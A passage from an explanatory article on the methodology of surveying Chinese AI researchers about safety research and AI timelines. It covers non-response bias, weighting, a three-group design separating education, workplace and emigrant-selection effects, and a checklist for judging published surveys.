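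| Early and late answers | 74% want more among those who reply at once (9% of those invited), 69% after the first reminder (7%) and 64% after the last (5%) | 65%, if non-respondents resemble the last group |
| Weighting by employer | Universities employ 75% of the population but 85% of respondents; 73% of university respondents and 53% of company respondents want more | 68% |

The follow-up is the best of these methods because it collects answers from people who ignored the main survey. It works only if the organizers choose those people at random and try hard to reach them, perhaps by a different channel. An optional link like the one from 2024 isn't enough. Even with 100 answers, the 58% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

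In China, a follow-up conflicts with using anonymous single-use codes, since the organizers wouldn't know who had already answered. They could instead set aside a few hundred people at random before the launch and send them only the two-question version, with separate codes. Suppose half of this group reply and 60% of them want more safety research. If everyone who would answer the long version would also answer the short one, the additional respondents are 29% of those invited, and the share of them who want more is

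(0.50 × 0.60 − 0.21 × 0.70) / 0.29 = 53%

This would show that people put off by the long questionnaire are, on average, less keen on safety research than those who answer it, 70% of whom want more of this research.

Comparing early and late answers requires no extra data collection, because survey software normally records when each one arrives. There should be enough late answers to examine, since reminders roughly doubled the ESPAI's response rate in 2022. But people who reply to a third reminder may just be busy, while those who never reply may object to the survey itself. Agreement between early and late respondents would therefore be only weak evidence that non-respondents hold similar views.

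Weighting corrects for groups that are too large or too small among the respondents. If Wₕ is a group's share of the population and pₕ is the share of its respondents who want more safety research, the weighted result is Σ Wₕpₕ. This works if the people who reply are typical of their group. But researchers who want more safety research might be twice as likely to reply as those who don't, in both universities and companies. In that case, the true share who want it in the example is about 52%, but weighting still gives 68%.

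Weighting can even make a result worse. If only a few company engineers feel free to answer, giving them more weight increases the influence of unusual people. Weighting also requires knowing the true size of each group, and nobody knows how many unpublished engineers work on AI in China.

### When non-response creates a national difference

A comparison between countries can be more reliable than either country's result, because similar errors largely cancel. Suppose 70% of respondents in China and 60% elsewhere want more safety research. If people who want more are 1.5 times as likely to reply as those who don't, in both places, the true shares are about 61% and 50%, and the difference is still roughly ten points.

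But if they are 1.6 times as likely to reply in China and no more likely elsewhere, the true share is about 60% in both, and the whole difference comes from who answered. A sponsor's name, for example, might attract people concerned about safety in one country and discourage them in another. The organizers should therefore run the same follow-up in every country.

### Three groups, one questionnaire

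If a difference remains, the organizers can investigate its cause by asking three groups the same questions in the same weeks:

- **Group A** was educated in China and works there.
- **Group B** was educated in China and works in the West.
- **Group C** was educated in the West and works there.

"Educated" here refers to the first degree, so many people in group B will also have a Western doctorate. The organizers should compare people with similar employers, career stages and subfields, or weight the groups to have the same mix of all three.

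The survey can randomly assign Chinese or English to everyone in groups A and B who is comfortable in both, while group C answers in English. It should also randomly split all three groups between the two ways of asking for a date.

A simple model shows what the three groups can reveal. Let a be the share in group A who want more safety research. Let w be the effect of working in the West instead of China, and e the effect of being educated there. Let s be how much emigrants already differed from those who stayed before they left. If these effects simply add up, the three shares are

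A = a  
B = a + s + w  
C = a + e + w

The difference B − A is therefore s + w, and C − B is e − s. The survey provides two differences, but there are three unknown effects. Suppose the shares are 70%, 60% and 50%. All of these explanations fit exactly:

| Explanation | Selection of emigrants (s) | Workplace (w) | Education (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emigrants were typical before they left | 0 | −10 points | −10 points |
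| Emigrants already wanted less safety research | −10 points | 0 | −20 points |
| Emigrants originally wanted more | +10 points | −20 points | 0 |

Surveying more people in each group would make the shares more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. To find out, the organizers need evidence about emigrants' views before they left. They could ask students in China whether they have accepted a place or job abroad, and compare those who have with their classmates. They could also ask group B how long they have lived abroad. If new arrivals think like group A and long-term emigrants think like group C, the workplace is a likely cause. But people who left ten years ago may always have been different from those leaving now, and some of those who disliked life abroad will have gone home.

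Surveying the same people before and after they move would be better, but it requires recording their identities, which is hard to reconcile with anonymity. A fourth group, educated in the West and working in China, would help separate the effects of education and workplace, but there are too few such people.

### Reading the pattern

| Pattern | Most likely cause | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
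| B resembles A, and C differs | Education or upbringing | Selection and workplace effects could cancel out |
| B resembles C, and A differs | Workplace | Emigrants may already have thought like Western researchers |
| B falls between A and C | A mixture | Many combinations fit equally well |
| B is well above or below both | Selection of emigrants | The experience of emigrating could also change opinions |
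| The gap between A and C shrinks when A answers in English | Language | The translation may be wrong, or Chinese may bring different things to mind |
| The gap appears with only one way of asking for a date | Question format | It may be chance, since such differences are hard to detect |

For example, suppose 70% of group A say on the Chinese questionnaire that they want more safety research, and 58% say so on the English one, compared with 50% of group C. Language then accounts for 12 points of the 20-point gap among bilingual researchers. The test can't show how large the language effect is for people whose English is too weak to take part.

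"Education" in the table also includes family, nationality and other influences from before graduation. "Workplace" includes employers, news sources, access to chips, and how freely people feel they can answer. If researchers in Beijing hide their doubts about safety research but their former classmates in California don't, the survey will show a workplace effect even if the two groups privately agree.

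A rough version of this comparison may be possible with existing data. About 330 graduates of Chinese universities probably answered the HLMI question in 2023. If 57% of them worked in China, as among NeurIPS authors in 2022, about 190 would be in group A and 140 abroad. AI Impacts would have to know where respondents worked. With groups this small, only a large difference could be detected, with one group's horizons about 1.5 times as long as the other's. All of them answered in English, so the data can't separate the effect of language from other causes. The comparison would still be the first direct evidence on whether Chinese-educated researchers at home and abroad expect different dates.

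### A checklist for published surveys

Readers can use these questions to judge any survey that claims to show what Chinese AI researchers think.

1. Which population does it describe? "Chinese" might refer to where people work, where they studied, or their nationality. Students and members of the public don't count as AI researchers.

2. Where did the names come from? A random sample from a list of authors or members can represent that list. An open link can't represent any known group, however many people click on it.

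3. What was the response rate in China, and what was it a percentage of? The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI were 15% of the people with working email addresses, but only about 13% of the roughly 21,800 authors on the original list. Look for a follow-up of non-respondents as well as a comparison of their backgrounds.

4. Can you read the questions in both languages? Check how the organizers translated "safety" and defined human-level AI. If they publish only an English version of a Chinese questionnaire, nobody can tell what respondents were asked.

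5. How did the survey ask for dates? Its forecasts are comparable only with answers to the same kind of question from about the same time. The date by which AI is 90% likely to reach human level is very different from the date by which 90% of people expect it.

6. Who paid for the survey, and whose name did respondents see? In China, also check whether officials approved the questions and whether they required any changes.

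7. How many Chinese researchers answered the particular question? The size of the whole survey doesn't matter here. With 36 people, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points, even if they are a perfect random sample.

8. Did the organizers register their plan in advance? If they compare two countries on 20 unrelated questions, there is a 64% chance of at least one "significant" difference even when no real differences exist. Grace and colleagues registered the 2023 survey and its analysis publicly. Readers should still compare the plan with the published results, because organizers can add comparisons later or leave out ones they had promised.
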